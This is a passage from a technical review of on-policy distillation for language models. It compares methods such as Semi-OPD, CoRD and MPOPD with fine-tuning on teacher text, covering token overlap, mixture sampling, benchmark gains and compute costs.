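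Semi-OPD did better for 14 of 17 teacher–student pairs on competition mathematics. To predict when it would help, the researchers measured how many of their 64 most probable next tokens the two models shared at each position in the initial student's answers. Pairs with less overlap tended to gain more from fixed text. The correlation between overlap and this gain, averaged over training, was −0.73. The table shows six of the pairs.

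| Student | Teacher | Initial overlap | Final gain from fixed text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-235B Instruct | 56.9% | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B Instruct | 62.5% | +9.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 63.4% | +13.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | +0.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B | Polaris-7B | 86.8% | −2.6 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | Its mathematics expert | 89.3% | −0.1 |

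The pair with the lowest overlap gained only 2.6 points, so overlap doesn't fully explain the gains. The 17 pairs aren't independent, because many share a student or a teacher. Both methods used the same learning rate, and tuning each one separately might change the gaps. The headline gain of 13.6 points, for Qwen3-1.7B with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, was measured with the student allowed to generate up to 16,000 tokens during on-policy distillation. When both methods had a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the gain was 9.5 points.

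The most informative experiment switched students from fixed text to fresh text partway through training. In pairs with low overlap, the student got worse after the switch and ended near the level of a student trained on fresh text throughout. In a pair with high overlap, the switch improved the student. Fresh text therefore seems to cause the problem in low-overlap pairs, whatever the starting point. Zhao and colleagues observe that answers tend to grow longer and more repetitive during on-policy distillation, which moves them further from anything the teacher would write.

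The fixed text still had to come from the student, since replacing it with the teacher's text gave worse results on the two pairs tested. Semi-OPD also did worse than on-policy distillation when the student was a base model (one without instruction training), whose initial answers were too poor to learn from. Where Semi-OPD worked, training was up to 11.4 times as fast because the teacher had to score the answers only once.

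If the loss scores only the tokens in the text, replacing the text changes both the prefixes and the tokens being scored. The experiment could therefore have mixed the effects of these two changes, since Semi-OPD doesn't use importance weights to correct for the old student's choices. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a loss that covers many possible next tokens at each prefix, and fixed text still did better.

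### Moving the text towards the teacher

In *CoRD*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that on-policy distillation rarely trains the student on good approaches it would seldom try by itself. They measured the KL divergence between student and teacher on two fixed sets of prefixes, one from the untrained student and one from text that follows the teacher's distribution. Before training, the divergence was 1.5 to 2.4 times as large on the second set as on the first.

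Their method leaves the loss alone and changes only who writes the prefixes. Each token comes from a mixture of the two models,

$$q_\alpha(a\mid s) \propto \pi_S(a\mid s)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_T(a\mid s)^{\alpha},$$

which equals the student at $\alpha = 0$ and the teacher at $\alpha = 1$. The student proposes a token, and the sampler keeps it with probability $\min(1, q_\alpha/\pi_S)$. Otherwise it draws a replacement from the tokens that $q_\alpha$ makes more likely than the student does.

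Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the teacher gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the mixture is 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31. The sampler always keeps the second and third tokens, and it rejects the first token 48% of the time. When it rejects the first token, it substitutes the third 72% of the time and the second otherwise. It therefore changes 29% of proposals, which is the total variation distance between the student and the mixture. No other method that samples exactly from the mixture can change fewer.

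With $\alpha = 0.6$, CoRD raised average pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points over on-policy distillation for all six students. It raised the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct by 1.2 to 3.4 points. These gains on five mathematics benchmarks are modest, but one 4-billion-parameter student didn't improve with on-policy distillation (20.7% before and after) and reached 22.3% with CoRD. The researchers tried doubling the training steps for on-policy distillation on one student, and it didn't help.

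They also checked that interruptions alone don't explain the gains. The figures below show how much of the initial divergence from the teacher disappeared after 40 training steps.

| How the text changes | 1.7B student, teacher's prefixes | 4B student, teacher's prefixes | 4B student, own prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (on-policy distillation) | 37.4% | 15.0% | −0.5% |
| CoRD | 44.4% | 21.7% | 11.9% |
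| Teacher writes tokens at random positions | 39.1% | 14.2% | −1.4% |
| Uniformly random replacements | 28.3% | 13.9% | −9.8% |

CoRD improved the 4B student on both the teacher's prefixes and the prefixes the student reached before training.

*Proposing Better Rollouts* derives the same mixture formula by looking for tokens that the teacher supports more than the student does, while limiting how far the text can move from the student's. It trains a third model to imitate the mixture, so the teacher doesn't have to run at every step. This method, MPOPD, raised average accuracy in mathematics from 28.5% to 35.4% for a 4-billion-parameter student and from 16.1% to 17.5% for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Part of the larger gain may come from more answers finishing. The 4B student's answers averaged 9,630 tokens with MPOPD, compared with 16,330 after on-policy distillation. The longer answers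 hardly varied in length across benchmarks, which suggests that most of them ran up to a length limit.

Semi-OPD and CoRD both train on text that fits the teacher better than the current student's text does, while keeping most of the student's own writing. Semi-OPD uses the student's old answers, which Zhao and colleagues found contain more tokens that the teacher rates as more probable than the student does. CoRD moves the text towards the teacher, replacing only about 6% or 7% of tokens in the runs for which the researchers report a rate.

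The two studies disagree about text written entirely by the teacher. It did worse than the student's old text in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but using it ($\alpha = 1$) gave CoRD's 4B student its best pass@1, 22.6%. Answer length may explain the difference, though neither study tested this. CoRD's training answers stopped at 320 tokens, which leaves a student little room to drift away from the teacher's prefixes, while Zhao and colleagues trained on answers of up to 4,096 or 16,384 tokens. CoRD also used base models as students, and they solved few problems before training, so there was less to learn from their own text.

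For long answers from a capable student, the evidence favours text that the student mostly writes and on which the teacher's advice is still useful. How far the text should shift towards what the teacher would write probably depends on the particular student and teacher.

### When the teacher's text is enough

In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) question how much of on-policy distillation's reported advantage comes from using the student's text. They studied a common task in industry, where developers train separate experts (in mathematics and tool use, for example) from one starting model and then combine their skills in one student. According to the paper, developers did this through on-policy distillation for GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, and by fine-tuning on the experts' text for MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash.

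The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method and used only questions that the teachers had answered successfully. With an 8-billion-parameter student, fine-tuning recovered 98.2% of the teachers' gains on one set of skills and 99.0% on another, while on-policy distillation recovered 97.9% and 99.3%. On-policy distillation used 15 and 23 times as many GPU-hours, mostly because the student had to keep generating new answers. The GPU-hour figures exclude generating the teachers' text, which a developer has to do only once.

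They then reran four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had beaten fine-tuning, from the papers on Open-MOPD, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD.

| Comparison | Published lead of on-policy distillation (points) | Lead with both methods tuned and successful teacher text |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | 6.0 | 0.1 |

Tuning was only part of the reason the gaps shrank. In the TCOD comparison, just rerunning the original fine-tuning recipe raised its score from 28.8 to 65.7. In three of the four comparisons, the researchers tuned on the same benchmarks they report, which may inflate both methods' scores.

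Keeping only successful answers raised fine-tuning's recovery by 6.5 and 7.0 percentage points on the two sets of skills, but raised recovery for the on-policy distillation methods by at most 1.6 points. This fits the noisy-expert theory, because checking the final answer removes many of the runs in which noise caused the teacher to make mistakes, and Sriraman and colleagues' offline learner has no such check. If noise always ruined the answer, the teacher would need about $1/(1-\eta)^H$ attempts for each success. That is practical for a teacher that usually succeeds, but not for one that fails almost every time.

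A shared starting model also makes the choice of roll-in less important, since the teacher's text is already close to what the student might write. The same applies to agents, which act over several turns and receive new information after each one. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) points out that a developer can choose separately which policy produces the earlier turns and which writes the start of the current action. Xie and colleagues tested taking the earlier turns from the teacher and the current response from the student. This combination recovered about as much as fully on-policy training and didn't need a live environment.

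Xie and colleagues found a trade-off when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with larger, 8-billion-parameter experts in three agent tasks. Fine-tuning recovered 99.3% of the experts' gains, compared with 73.3% for on-policy distillation. But fine-tuning also lowered the student's average score on skills outside the training tasks by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 points for on-policy distillation.

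Liang and colleagues found the opposite ranking within the trained skills. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, training on the teacher's text averaged 30.2% on mathematics and programming, while on-policy distillation averaged 37.2%. When the teacher was a further-trained version of the student, the scores were closer, at 58.1% and 59.3%. The two studies used different tasks and tuning, so we can't tell from them which text is better when the teacher is much larger. In both studies, the choice of text made little difference to the trained skills when both models came from the same starting point.
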